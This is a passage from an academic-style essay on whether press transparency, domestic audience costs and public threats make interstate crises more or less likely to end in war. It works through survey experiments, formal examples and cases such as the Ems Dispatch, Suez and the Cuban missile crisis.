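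Newspapers in non-democracies under-reported protests and other non-violent action by the regime's opponents, largely ignored government atrocities and over-reported rebel ones. Newspapers in democracies did the opposite. Baum and Zhukov attribute the democratic pattern mostly to commerce, since editors want stories that are surprising, dramatic and preferably bad. They quote an American news executive who observes that a plane that takes off and flies safely isn't really news. In non-democracies, the state can impose its preferences through ownership, licensing and the fear that makes editors censor themselves. The state owns 23.1 percent of newspapers in the average non-democracy and 3.5 percent in the average democracy.

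Baum and Zhukov consider Libya a hard test of their theory. The Arab Spring had the world's attention, and so many people were reporting from the region online that anyone could check a lopsided story fairly easily. If newspapers' coverage diverged even then, it should diverge more over an obscure border dispute. But the uprising was a civil war, and the study measures which events newspapers covered, not which statements by two rival governments they printed. Applying it to a crisis between states therefore requires an inference. Peace is the status quo between two countries not at war, so a free press that favors change and drama will presumably give talk of war more room than talk of patience.

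An earlier finding by Baum and Groeling bears directly on Nasser and Saddam. During major American uses of force, criticism of the president from his own party received significantly more coverage than criticism from the opposition. Editors find criticism from the president's own party more newsworthy because it is less expected. A foreign leader who follows American politics through the news will therefore tend to think a president's supporters are more divided than they are, and may conclude that the president is bluffing.

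Censorship might give a rival government a picture that is easier to interpret, though not an accurate one, because controlled newspapers have biases of their own. When a state-owned newspaper starts publishing hostile articles, a foreign ministry can reasonably suspect that somebody in the government wanted them published, whereas a hostile editorial in a free newspaper may reflect only the editor's opinion or a lack of other news. But a government that controls the press can also produce as much hostility as it likes for its own purposes, and no competing newspaper will contradict it.

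Reading more newspapers is informative only if they decide separately what to print. Baum and Zhukov (2018), in *Media Ownership and News Coverage of International Conflict*, studied 591,532 articles on the wars in Kosovo, Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya. Newspapers with the same owner were similar in whether they covered a war, how much they wrote about policy rather than personalities, and how wide a range of topics they included. A foreign analyst who finds the same alarming story in ten papers from one chain therefore learns little more than he would from one of them. Common ownership mattered more in countries without press freedom, while newspapers in countries with it paid more attention to what local competitors printed. A free press thus gives readers more varied coverage, which helps impartial readers but also gives biased readers more stories from which to pick those that support their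 views.

### When the hostility is real

The argument so far assumes that openness gives a false impression. In later work, Lord adds that an accurate impression can be just as dangerous. She points out in the 2001 essay that some wars result from conflicting goals, and two governments that want incompatible things may only get angrier when they see this more clearly. In *The Perils and Promise of Global Transparency* (2006), she examines when openness does harm. Aftergood (2006), in *The Limits of Transparency*, quotes her warning that it can "highlight hostility and fuel vicious cycles of belligerent words and deeds". It can also expose a country's vulnerability and so encourage the strong to attack the weak.

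Transparency can also lead to war by exposing a country's vulnerability, even when neither side misunderstands the other. Suppose a strong state values its neighbour's territory at 100 and would suffer losses of 60 if it attacked. Its chance of winning is 80 percent if the neighbour's army is weak and 20 percent if the army is good, and it thinks the two equally likely. Without further information, its chance of winning is 50 percent, so it expects a net loss of 10 from attacking, and this uncertainty protects a weak neighbour from invasion. If the strong state can see that the army is weak, it expects a net gain of 20 and invades.

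The result reverses if the strong state would lose only 40 by attacking. It would then attack a neighbour it knew nothing about, since 50 minus 40 is still a gain. Openness would save a neighbour with a good army, because attacking it would bring a gain of 20 and a loss of 40. Whether openness prevents or provokes an attack therefore depends on what the stronger state would have done without the information. The example also ignores bargaining. Openness may lead a country that is visibly weak to hand over the territory without a fight.

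The main case studies in Lord's book provide less evidence about crises between states. One covers the role of information in the Rwandan genocide of 1994, which took place inside one country, though it supports her claim that some of the technologies and media that break a government's hold on information can also spread hatred and lies. The other is Singapore, whose government has kept control of information in an otherwise fairly open society. Aftergood, who campaigns against government secrecy, calls the ill effects of too much transparency "still a rather hypothetical problem" because governments continue to control so much information. Lord herself thinks transparency is good for international politics on balance, but she disputes the expectation that it will bring peace.

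### The trouble with seven cases

Comparing a crisis with a similar one between closed governments would help show whether openness made it worse, but Finel and Lord have no such matched pairs. In the Sino-Soviet dispute of 1969, two communist governments with controlled newspapers did not go to general war, even though their soldiers killed one another on the Ussuri River. But both sides had nuclear weapons, and the dispute differs from Fashoda in so many other ways that it cannot show what Britain and France would have done under censorship. The claim that Fashoda might not have happened without transparency is therefore an informed guess.

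The seven cases also leave out any quarrels that openness settled before they became crises. Suppose 100 quarrels between open states led to ten crises, five of which ended in war, while 100 quarrels between closed states led to 40 crises, eight of which ended in war. Crises between open states would be more likely to end in war (half would, compared with a fifth for closed states), but open states would still fight fewer wars. Finel and Lord's seven cases do not rule this out. They can show that openness sometimes makes a crisis worse, and suggest how, but they cannot show how often this happens.

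In *Promoting Peace with Information*, Lindley (2006) raises a different objection, that the same information can worsen a crisis and then help end it. He studied the first five crises handled by the Concert of Europe, the meetings through which the great powers managed their disputes after the Napoleonic Wars. Transparency aggravated these crises at several points and raised the odds of war. It also helped end two of them peacefully and led to peaceful standoffs in two more.

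The first of the five shows how this can happen. In late 1814 Russia occupied Poland and backed Prussia's claim to Saxony. Tsar Alexander boasted that he had 200,000 men in the duchy of Warsaw and dared the other powers to drive him out, and the Prussian minister called resistance to his plans "tantamount to a declaration of war". On 3 January 1815 Austria, Britain and France signed a secret alliance against Russia and Prussia. The British foreign secretary revealed it to the tsar the next day, and Russia made Prussia back down. This hostile news settled the matter because it was true and came from someone with the authority to say it.

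This is a good answer to the claim that hostile information is always harmful, but a weaker one to Finel and Lord, because the tsar learned of the alliance through private disclosure and did not have to pick it out from many editorials.

Lindley concludes that the effects of transparency depend heavily on existing conditions, and his work on United Nations peacekeeping gives some idea of which ones matter. In Cambodia and Namibia, where people had few sources of news and wild rumours were spreading, broadcasts by the peacekeepers calmed fears about the elections. In Cyprus the peacekeepers were much less successful at reassuring the two sides. When one side worked on a fortification near the buffer zone, the other could not always tell permitted repairs from forbidden improvements. Both were so suspicious that an honest report might not persuade them. New information seems to help most where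 people have little of it and have not yet made up their minds, neither of which is true of old rivals with busy newspapers.

### Noise without newspapers

Governments can also confuse each other without the press. In *Lost in Transmission*, Casler and Jost (2025) study what they call transmission noise, in which a leader's meaning changes before the message reaches the other country. Leaders rarely deliver a message personally. Officials draft it, put it into diplomatic language and send it, and soldiers may have to move to match it. If these people do not know what the leader wants, or want something else, the rival receives a message the leader did not intend.

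According to Casler and Jost, the amount of noise depends on how a government organizes contact between its leader and its officials. They call institutions "open" if rules and habits keep information moving regularly between the two, and "closed" if they obstruct it. This internal openness differs from public transparency, since a dictatorship could have it and a democracy with a free press could lack it.

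Casler and Jost use archives from six countries to test the theory on India, which reformed its institutions in the mid-1960s. In 1962, before the reforms, India's closed institutions sent confused signals during border negotiations with China. They argue that Beijing misjudged Indian intentions as a result, and that this helped bring on the war. India's messages were much clearer in its negotiations with Pakistan over their 1965 war. Pakistan's decision-making was poorly coordinated and prone to misreading those messages, but the two governments still reached an understanding at the Tashkent summit the next year.

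India was a democracy in both years, so a difference in regime type cannot explain the change. But the adversary and the prime minister, among other things, were different, and two crises are too few to separate their effects from that of the reforms. Clearer messages did not prevent the war of 1965, but they seem to have made it easier to settle.

Closed states also send contradictory messages. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet government, which had no free press to contradict it, sent Washington strikingly different messages within days, and American officials struggled to tell whether Moscow would accept a peaceful solution. Publicity can add to such confusion. In the Korean nuclear crisis of 2017, officials in Pyongyang misunderstood American messages because White House officials were contradicting the president, often in public. Censoring the newspapers would have hidden some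 of the contradictions from the North Koreans, but they still would not have known which official to believe.

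## The case that domestic audiences push leaders towards war

A public threat can lead to war even when the rival understands it perfectly. In the signalling model, audience costs make the threat believable because the leader would be punished at home for backing down. If the rival still refuses to give way, the leader has to choose between that punishment and war.

Suppose two countries claim the same province. For the leader of one of them, conceding it is worth −2 and war is worth −4, so she concedes if the dispute is private. Now suppose she has promised in a speech to fight, and voters will punish her for breaking that promise, a penalty of 3 (the "audience cost"). Conceding is now worth −5, so she fights, even though her views of the province and of war haven't changed. A penalty below 2 would have let her back down, but a rival who knew that would have had no reason to believe her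 threat.

She may make the speech anyway. It gets her 0 if the rival yields and −4 if he doesn't, so it beats a certain −2 if she thinks he will probably yield. Suppose the rival has the same payoffs, and each leader sees a 60 percent chance that the other will yield to a public threat. Each then expects −1.6 from a threat and −2 from a quiet concession. If both speak on the same day, both then prefer fighting to retreating, and each ends up with −4. Fearon's theory allows for this. Snyder and Borghard (2011) explain in *The Cost of Empty Threats* that war can follow if both sides lock themselves in before either learns which is more resolved.

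Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, found that backing down can become so politically damaging that a president has an incentive to fight a war he will not win. Their two large survey experiments measured a president's approval after every possible outcome of a crisis, including war.

### Whether voters punish a retreat

It is hard to tell from history whether voters punish leaders for empty threats. Leaders who expect severe punishment will avoid retreating, so the retreats historians can study may be the ones voters were likely to forgive.

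Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, got around this problem with experiments. In one, a representative sample of 1,127 American adults read about a country that sent its army to take over a neighbour. Half read that the president stayed out, and the other half read that he threatened to use force but never used it. In both versions the invader won. Tomz randomly varied the invader's motives, strength and type of government, and whether the invasion would affect American safety and prosperity, so that no single detail could drive the result. Of those who read about the empty threat, 49 percent disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with 33 percent of those who read that he stayed out. In other experiments in the series, the penalty grew as the president escalated further before retreating.

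The penalty affects a leader's decisions only if he expects it. In 2006 Tomz and three students put nearly the same story to 47 members of the British House of Commons, with a prime minister in place of the president. *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs* (Tomz 2009) reports that 59 percent of those who heard the empty-threat version expected most voters to disapprove, against 15 percent of those who heard the other. The sample was small, and the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. In the American experiment, slightly less than half of the public disapproved of the empty threat. If British voters are similar, many politicians overestimate the punishment, and a leader could refuse to back down for fear of a penalty that is mostly imagined.

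The 16-point difference in the American experiment probably overstates the trap. When a president makes an empty threat, voters may dislike that he threatened force as well as that he broke his word. *Chapter 5 Audience costs (Week 7)*, a set of course notes, credits Kertzer and Brutger (2016) with the objection that such experiments are "double-barreled" because they do not separate the two. Voters penalize a leader for belligerence whether she then fights or retreats, so that penalty gives her no reason to fight. If 2 of the 3 points in the province example were a penalty for making the threat at all, she would compare −5 for conceding with −6 for war, and concede. Tomz's experiment also has no version in which the president goes to war, so it cannot show whether voters would have preferred that. Trager and Vavreck designed their experiments partly to fill this gap.

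Presidents can also explain why they backed down. Snyder and Borghard cite a survey experiment by Levendusky and Horowitz in which the penalty for backing down was much smaller when the president cited new information that made retreat prudent. They add that a survey draws respondents' attention directly to the broken promise, while news coverage may not.

### Leaders who backed down

Snyder and Borghard searched the crises after 1945 for leaders who suffered for making empty threats, and found hardly any. Leaders seldom make threats that clearly commit them. They warn of "grave consequences" and leave the time, place and method open, so that they can later claim to have done what they promised. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's earlier study of twentieth-century crises found no threat that created a new commitment for the leader.

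In the Suez crisis of 1956, the threat was unusually clear. On 30 October, Britain and France gave Egypt twelve hours to withdraw its forces from the Suez Canal and let British and French troops occupy positions along it. Nasser refused. The allies bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then stopped on 6 November under American financial pressure. According to the theory, voters should have punished Prime Minister Anthony Eden for stopping. But more Britons had opposed the military action than supported it, and a few days after the ceasefire 53 percent approved of his handling of the crisis. Labour attacked Eden for making the threat and hardly at all for failing to carry it out. He resigned in January, chiefly because of ill health, although some hawkish Conservatives may have encouraged him to go. His party increased its majority at the next election.

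The British public made it easier for Eden to retreat, but it had also made his threat less frightening. An adviser to Nasser recalled that films of a mass antiwar rally in Trafalgar Square persuaded the Egyptian president to drop his plan to go into hiding and fight a guerrilla war.

The Iran hostage crisis hurt President Jimmy Carter politically. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979. At first, most Americans backed Carter's patience, and 70 percent opposed bombing Iran's main oil terminal even if Iran put the hostages on trial. By January 1980, 58 percent thought he should have acted more strongly. He did not explicitly threaten force until April. He attempted a rescue that failed, and in November he lost the election to a more hawkish opponent. Snyder and Borghard conclude that Americans punished Carter for weakness and incompetence rather than for a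 mismatch between his words and his actions. They also think public impatience helped push him into making the threats.

This is evidence against the theory of audience costs, but it only partly eases the worry that audiences push leaders towards war. Carter was under pressure to fight whether or not he had promised to. Keeping his threats private might have made them easier to drop, but Americans would still have known about the hostages.

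The same kind of pressure may have preceded the 1962 war between India and China. Snyder and Borghard chose this case because India's domestic politics seemed to fit the theory unusually well. From 1959, Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru published India's diplomatic correspondence with China at parliament's urging, and the angry reaction made it hard for him to trade territory for a settlement. Casler and Jost instead blame confused signals for the war, though both explanations could be true.

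In 2012 the diplomatic historian Marc Trachtenberg examined an overlapping set of great-power crises and was equally sceptical. According to a reply by Slantchev, Trachtenberg's main claims are that democratic leaders seldom make commitments that could expose them to audience costs, that opponents ignore the commitments they do make, and that other factors explain the outcomes better. Slantchev answers that leaders who take such care to avoid audience costs must think the costs are real. Trachtenberg's cases are also poorly suited to judging whether audiences cause wars. The course notes quote his rule that each crisis had to be "settled without war", which excludes any crisis in which a public threat trapped a leader into fighting.

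### When threats harden the other side

American opinion on Iran hardened before Carter explicitly threatened force, so something other than a broken promise must have caused it. An injury like the seizure of an embassy often makes a country's citizens want to fight, though it ought to make them more cautious if they weigh the harm of resisting against the benefit. In *Coercion and Provocation*, Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) call this reaction provocation and explain it by reputation and honour. A threat or an attack makes fighting more harmful, but it can increase the harm of giving way by more.

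In the province example, suppose the rival threatens an especially destructive war, which lowers the value of war from −4 to −5. If he makes the threat privately, conceding might become slightly more humiliating and fall from −2 to −3, so the leader still concedes. If he makes it publicly, her voters may feel that he has insulted the whole country, and conceding might fall to −6. She then fights, even though the threat has made war look worse.

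Dafoe and colleagues tested whether provocation exists by giving Americans an account of a confrontation between American and Chinese military planes over the East China Sea. The share willing to use force to back American claims was 40 percent when the account included no attack and 64 percent when it included an attack that killed an American. Respondents who read about the attack also accepted higher economic losses, more military casualties and a greater risk of war.

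The researchers also tested whether an attack changes people's minds simply by revealing that China is more aggressive than they had thought. They added a version in which the planes flew dangerously close together and collided by chance, killing the American pilot, and compared it with one in which the planes narrowly missed. Respondents drew similar conclusions about China's intentions and strength from both, but those who read about the collision wanted a stronger response. In another version, the pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol. His death did not make people want a stronger response, so they were not merely trying to justify a loss the country had already suffered.

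The experiment is good evidence that a death in a confrontation can provoke the public, but weaker evidence about verbal threats. For those, Dafoe and colleagues rely on historical examples, such as the XYZ Affair of the 1790s, when a French demand for bribes from American diplomats caused an uproar in the United States. They infer from such cases that incidents are more provocative when they are public, explicit and insulting, and when nobody apologizes, but their experiments did not test publicity by itself. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest that provocation might explain why governments often make their demands privately first.

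### The Ems Dispatch

By July 1870, a relative of King Wilhelm of Prussia had accepted an invitation to become king of Spain, and France feared having the same dynasty on two of its borders. On 6 July the French foreign minister, the duc de Gramont, told parliament that France would not allow it, and clearly hinted at war. The relative withdrew on 12 July. This met France's public demand, but its hawkish newspapers and deputies were not satisfied, and Gramont ordered his ambassador to make the king promise never to support such a candidacy again.

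The ambassador approached the king at the spa town of Ems on 13 July. Wilhelm politely refused to give the promise and later sent an aide to say he had nothing to add. Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian minister-president, received a telegram reporting these exchanges and cut it down so that the king seemed to have curtly dismissed the ambassador. He then released his version to the newspapers. Dafoe and colleagues quote his description of it as a "red rag to taunt the Gallic bull". Crowds in Paris called for war, and France declared it on 19 July.

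Bismarck needed the newspapers because the insult would have had much less effect in a private note. The French ambassador's reports did not describe an insult, so the ministers in Paris had a more accurate account than the crowds outside. But the public version made it politically dangerous for them to act on what they knew. The deputy Adolphe Thiers protested in parliament that France had already won on the substance and was going to war over a point of form.

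France might have gone to war even without the dispatch. Gramont's speech had already committed the government publicly, and France had demanded a guarantee before Bismarck edited the telegram. French ministers also believed that their army was ready and would win, which may be partly why they went to war. Bismarck published a misleading fragment, and publishing the whole telegram would probably have calmed people, so openness was not really at fault. The case shows how a government can use newspapers to put its rival's leaders under pressure at home, even without a free press of its own.

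### The American press in 1898

The Spanish-American War is the standard example of newspapers pushing a government into war, but historians dispute it. Cuba had been in revolt against Spain since 1895, and two New York papers, William Randolph Hearst's *Journal* and Joseph Pulitzer's *World*, competed for readers with lurid stories about Spanish cruelty. On 9 February 1898 the *Journal* printed a stolen private letter in which the Spanish minister in Washington called President William McKinley weak. Six days later the American battleship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour, killing more than 250 men. The *Journal* blamed an enemy almost at once. As Dafoe and colleagues note, nobody knew at the time whether the explosion was an accident or an attack, but the American public was outraged. By the end of April the two countries were at war. A 1976 US Navy investigation concluded that the explosion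 had probably started inside the ship.

W. Joseph Campbell, who has studied the press of the period, thinks Hearst almost certainly never told an illustrator in Cuba that if he furnished the pictures, Hearst would furnish the war. The story comes from a memoir by a journalist who was not in New York or Cuba at the time, and Hearst denied it. Campbell also finds little sign that the sensational papers influenced McKinley's decisions. Their readers were concentrated in New York, and editors elsewhere often had their own reasons for supporting the Cubans. Much of the cruelty the papers described was real. Spain had forced hundreds of thousands of rural Cubans into guarded towns, where many died of hunger and disease. A sober Senate speech in March about these conditions seems to have moved people who ignored the *Journal*.

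Domestic audiences may have pushed the United States and Spain towards war even if Hearst's role was small. The historian John Offner argues that neither government wanted the war but both faced heavy political pressure at home. Republicans in Congress feared losing the autumn elections if McKinley did nothing about Cuba, and Spanish ministers feared that giving up the island without a fight could bring down the monarchy. On this reading, both governments, like the leader who has made her speech, risked punishment at home if they backed down, and newspapers were only one source of that pressure.

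### Newly opened media markets

Jack Snyder and Karen Ballentine argued in *Nationalism and the Marketplace of Ideas* (1996) that greater freedom of speech can make nationalist conflict worse in a country that has only just lifted censorship. Such a country may have few of the opposition parties, experienced journalists and rival newspapers that can challenge a nationalist story in established democracies. Snyder and Ballentine were answering human rights organizations and scholars who saw free debate as the natural remedy for nationalist myths.

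The remedy assumes that citizens hear competing claims and that somebody checks them. Snyder and Ballentine think that newly opened media markets often lack both conditions. Politicians and businessmen from the old regime may still own many of the broadcasters and printing presses. They now need popular support, and they can win it without giving up much power or money by appealing to the nation against its enemies. Inexperienced journalists and weak institutions do little to check their claims. The audience may also be divided by language, region or ethnicity, so that each group hears only its own side.

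Nationalist newspapers can be profitable even if most readers are moderate. Suppose 60 percent of a country's readers prefer moderate news and 40 percent prefer nationalist news. A single newspaper would get the most readers by being moderate. If four more papers open, three can share the moderate readers and two the nationalists, so that each has a fifth of the market. The readers' opinions have not changed, but two papers now earn their revenue from supplying nationalist claims to people who never see them challenged.

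Snyder and Ballentine's cases include Weimar Germany, where the nationalist magnate Alfred Hugenberg supplied many provincial papers with ready-made news, as well as Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. The cases fit the argument reasonably well, but the Yugoslav and Rwandan conflicts were mainly struggles within a state. Some of the damage also came from authoritarian control of the media. Slobodan Milošević stirred up Serbian nationalism largely through television he controlled. The argument therefore counts against opening the media without building the institutions that make debate useful, as Snyder and Ballentine themselves concluded. It applies much less to a long-established democracy with a varied press.

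### Public anger in authoritarian states

When Tomz asked British members of parliament whether a democratic leader or a dictator was more likely to lose power by backing down, 46 percent chose the democrat and 32 percent the dictator. Those who chose the dictator said he has nobody to share the blame with, depends on looking strong, and may be killed if he loses power.

Most of the recent evidence comes from China. Weiss (2013) argues in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* that an authoritarian government can show resolve by allowing people to protest against a foreign country. The protests might turn against the government, and stopping them is risky, so tolerating them makes it harder to back down later. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, Beijing let large protests go ahead. In 2001, when an American surveillance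 plane collided with a Chinese fighter, it prevented protests, which left it freer to compromise. A democratic government cannot easily suppress public anger this way.

Survey experiments suggest that Chinese citizens dislike empty threats too. Li and Chen (2018) surveyed 5,375 Chinese adults and found substantial disapproval of such threats, because people feared for their country's international reputation. Weiss and Dafoe (2019), in *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, ran two experiments, one with a hypothetical dispute and one that reminded people of recent events. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened force, but they approved of bluster, or vague threats that came to nothing. A Chinese leader can therefore sound tough at little risk if he keeps his threats vague, much like the Western leaders in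 Snyder and Borghard's cases.

A leader may also be able to calm the public. Quek and Johnston (2018), in *Can China Back Down?*, asked Chinese respondents about a hypothetical conflict with Japan in which their leader made concessions. His approval rose if he threatened economic sanctions instead of force, appealed to China's identity as a peaceful nation, stressed the economic cost of war, or accepted mediation by the United Nations. It did not rise if he backed down in response to American military threats, which may instead make the public more hostile. A foreign government that wants China to compromise could therefore make compromise harder by openly threatening China.

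Public threats from Beijing can also provoke the other side. Chubb (2024), in *Chinese Nationalism, PRC Resolve, and Crisis Escalation*, surveyed 799 foreign policy experts, most of them in the Indo-Pacific region, about a crisis between China and their own country. He compared their views before and after Beijing issued a public threat, encouraged outrage online and permitted street protests. The experts now thought China more likely to use force and less likely to back down, as the signalling model predicts. But they did not generally become more willing to accommodate China, and the main effect on their policy preferences was provocation. A credible threat helps the country making it only if the other side would rather concede than fight, and public anger in one country seems to make the other less willing to concede.

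### More disputes started, but more peace

Case studies and surveys cannot show whether these dangers outweigh the caution that audience costs create in rivals. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, tried to measure both. In their model, two countries each choose every month whether to behave peacefully, make a threat or show of force, or attack. The harsher of the two choices determines whether the next month begins in peace, crisis or war. A country incurs its audience cost if it de-escalates while its opponent does not. The researchers estimated the costs for each of 125 countries that best fitted the disputes recorded between 1993 and 2007, then calculated the effect of raising those costs slightly.

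| Effect of raising country A's audience costs | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| A starts disputes more often | 81% |
| A backs down less often | 78% |
| Its opponent, B, backs down more often | 75% |
| B starts disputes less often | 84% |
| The two countries are at peace more often in the long run | 65% |

The table counts each pair of countries twice, once from each side. The first two rows support the pessimists. A leader who cannot easily back down is more dangerous to face, and knowing this encourages him to start disputes. But his opponent also knows it and becomes more careful, and on balance this second effect is larger. When Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco raised both countries' audience costs (the domestic penalty for backing down) together in their model, peace became more common in 80 percent of pairs.

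Some cases are worse than the average. In the estimates for Israel and Lebanon, a one-unit increase in Lebanon's audience costs cut the probability of peace by about ten percentage points. Both countries started fewer disputes, but neither could easily end them, and the disputes lasted three or four months longer over the range of audience costs that the researchers examined.

These results address a slightly different question from the one raised by the province example. The model gives each country a fixed audience cost, which a speech cannot increase during a crisis, so it cannot show how often leaders make it harder for themselves to back down by speaking publicly. The table also defines "peace" as the absence of both crises and wars, so a fall in minor crises could hide a rise in wars. Countries with a free press tend to have higher estimated audience costs, but the correlation is weak,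 at only 0.13.

Having a long-standing rival matters more. Democracies with such a rival tend to have somewhat lower audience costs than those without. On average, the costs in these rivalrous democracies are roughly similar to those in autocracies like China that have legal procedures for removing a leader. South Korea's are close to North Korea's. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco suggest that voters who live with a constant threat give their leaders more freedom to avoid a war. If so, audience costs put somewhat less pressure on leaders to fight in some of the countries most likely to face a crisis, and also add somewhat less credibility to their threats.

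## The case for settling crises in private

If leaders sometimes fight because voters would punish them for backing down, they might do better to bargain where voters cannot see them. Supporters of this third position agree with the optimists that rivals need information about each other, but want to keep the public out of the bargaining until it is over.

### Why a quiet threat can work

On Fearon's account, a private threat should do little to convince an opponent, because a leader can drop it without losing support at home. Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) accepts that private threats are less believable but argues that they can be just as effective as public ones. In his model, the government receiving the threat also has a domestic audience, which makes it harder for that government to give in to a public threat.

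Suppose a government holds an island that a rival wants. For its leader, handing the island over quietly is worth −10 and war is worth −30. Handing it over after a public ultimatum is worth −25, because voters would punish her for giving in. If she refuses and the rival is bluffing, she loses nothing. She will therefore concede to a private threat if she thinks it is more than about 33 percent likely to be genuine, but to a public one only if she thinks it is more than about 83 percent likely to be. She would hand over the island if she thought a private threat was 50 percent likely to be genuine, but would refuse a public threat she thought was 80 percent likely to be genuine, and her refusal would probably lead to war.

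A private threat can work even if it gives her no new information. If every rival that wants the island sends a secret note, including those that would never fight, the note is no evidence of resolve. She still gives way if she already believed that half of such rivals would fight. In this example, secrecy prevents a war by making it easier to concede. It doesn't reveal who is bluffing, so bluffers win islands too. If she had thought only a fifth of such rivals would fight, she would ignore the note, and the rival would have to go public or give up.

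Private threats may also carry some information. Trager (2024), in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, cites Anne Sartori's argument that a government has to protect its reputation in bargaining. A diplomat caught bluffing will find it harder to be believed later, even if the bluff never becomes public.

Kurizaki illustrates his argument with the Alaska boundary dispute. In 1903 the United States and Britain, which then handled Canada's foreign affairs, sent the dispute to a tribunal of three Americans, two Canadians and the British judge Lord Alverstone. President Theodore Roosevelt let British ministers know privately that if the tribunal failed, he would mark the boundary where he wanted it. Alverstone sided with the Americans in October, and the British government could present the result as a judge's ruling instead of a surrender. The threat may not have decided his vote, since the American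 legal claim was fairly strong. Canadians were furious with Britain anyway, which suggests that keeping a threat private helps less when the concession is a loss of territory, which a government usually can't hide.

### What the White House noticed

Katagiri and Min (2018), in *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, tested how much attention officials give to private messages. They studied the Berlin crisis of 1958–1963, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev twice issued ultimatums over the Western presence in West Berlin. They collected 3,977 State Department cables (mostly reports of private conversations), 3,726 White House documents, and 10,715 public statements from the Soviet side, translated by an American intelligence service. They coded several hundred passages from each collection by hand and used these to train a statistical model to identify the others in which a Soviet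 willingness to use force over Berlin was expressed or perceived.

Katagiri and Min also counted 91 hostile acts reported in *The New York Times*. One was the building of the Berlin Wall, and in 81 others military convoys or transports were stopped or held. They then looked at whether White House concern rose in the weeks when these acts and statements occurred. The table gives their estimates of the total effect over time, using only statements by senior Soviet officials. The estimates control for American elections, other disputes between the two countries and the change of president.

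| One additional signal | Rise in White House documents expressing concern, without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile act | 15% | 12% |
| Private statement | 8% | 5% |
| Public statement | 2% | 3% |

Audience cost theory predicts that public statements are much more credible than private ones. Katagiri and Min find the reverse and attribute it to noise. American officials had far more to read than they could absorb, and of 172 National Security Council meetings between 1958 and Kennedy's death, only 13 explicitly discussed Germany or Berlin. A public statement also has to serve several audiences at once. When President Nixon appealed to Americans in November 1969 to support his Vietnam policy, the North Vietnamese heard the speech too, and accused him of trying to undermine the secret peace talks. If public statements are noisier, they should vary more in how threatening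 they are than private ones, and Soviet statements on Berlin did.

The noise in this case came from a country without a free press. Censorship evidently did not give Washington a clear public signal, which weakens the idea that closed governments are easier to understand. The study is also a poor test of threats by democracies, because their leaders have more to fear from breaking a public promise.

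The ranking of private above public statements is less secure than the table suggests. The estimate for senior officials' public statements is so imprecise that their true effect could be as large as that of private ones. The two collections were also compiled differently, since diplomats write cables about conversations they think matter, while the translators recorded broadcasts in bulk. Even if private statements were noticed more, that does not mean they were reassuring, and on average they were more hostile than the public ones.

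*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats* reports a contrary result from a survey of 1,203 Americans, who judged how likely a country was to stand firm in a crisis. Both public and private threats made them think it more likely, and public threats had a slightly larger effect. The two results are compatible, because a public threat may be more convincing once somebody notices it but much less likely to be noticed. The survey respondents read one short description in which nothing competed with the threat for their attention.

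Katagiri and Min also discuss October 1973, when the Nixon administration put American forces on high alert to warn Moscow against intervening in the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Many Soviet leaders thought Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal. The misreading supports their argument about public signals, but they overstate the case for private ones by describing Leonid Brezhnev's threat to act alone as public. The message that led to the alert was a private letter to Nixon.

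### The missiles in Cuba

On 16 October 1962 President Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He met secretly with a small group of advisers until he told the public on 22 October. On the first day they talked mostly about bombing the sites, but by the end of the week Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade, which gave Khrushchev time to reconsider. Reporters had worked out much of the story by then, and Kennedy asked *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* to delay publishing it.

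Kennedy's brother Robert, the attorney general, later wrote that they would have taken a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide in public and within 24 hours. He was not a neutral witness, but recordings of the meetings show that several advisers did change their minds. Republicans in Congress had been accusing Kennedy for weeks of ignoring a Soviet build-up in Cuba, so an announcement on 16 October would probably have brought immediate demands for an attack. Kurizaki's argument does not cover this use of secrecy, because Kennedy was using it to gain time to think and was not yet bargaining with anyone.

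On 26 October, Khrushchev offered in a private letter to remove the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day, Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, which also demanded that the Americans take their Jupiter nuclear missiles out of Turkey. Kennedy now had a private offer and a public one with different terms. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel, 2023), a thesis on the crisis, examines how leaders weigh such messages against each other, among other questions.

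Kennedy thought many people would consider the trade fair, and his officials regarded the Jupiters as obsolete. But accepting it openly would have looked like abandoning an ally under threat, so he publicly answered only the first letter. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would be gone in four or five months, as long as Moscow did not present this as part of the deal. Khrushchev announced on 28 October that he was withdrawing his missiles, and the Americans had removed theirs from Turkey by the following April.

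The trade fits Kurizaki's model closely. The Jupiters had little military value, so Kennedy mainly risked political damage by giving them up, and secrecy removed most of that risk. But only his half of the bargain was hidden. Khrushchev had to announce his retreat on the radio, and Katagiri and Min write that this loss of face weakened him, though they also think it helped clear the way for the 1963 nuclear test ban treaty.

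The secret offer may not have ended the crisis. The historians Aleksandr Fursenko and Timothy Naftali, who worked from Soviet records, concluded that Khrushchev had already decided to accept Kennedy's public terms when Dobrynin's report reached him. If so, the offer made his retreat easier but did not cause it. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, disclosed 25 years later that Kennedy had also prepared a way for the United Nations secretary-general to propose the Turkish trade in public. Kennedy might therefore have accepted an open bargain rather than go to war, even though it would have hurt him more politically.

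Public statements also helped resolve the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy's televised speech made it very hard for him to let the Soviet missiles stay, and Khrushchev could see that. Khrushchev broadcast his acceptance because diplomatic messages took hours to arrive. The following year, the two governments set up a direct line between Moscow and Washington so that private messages could travel quickly too.

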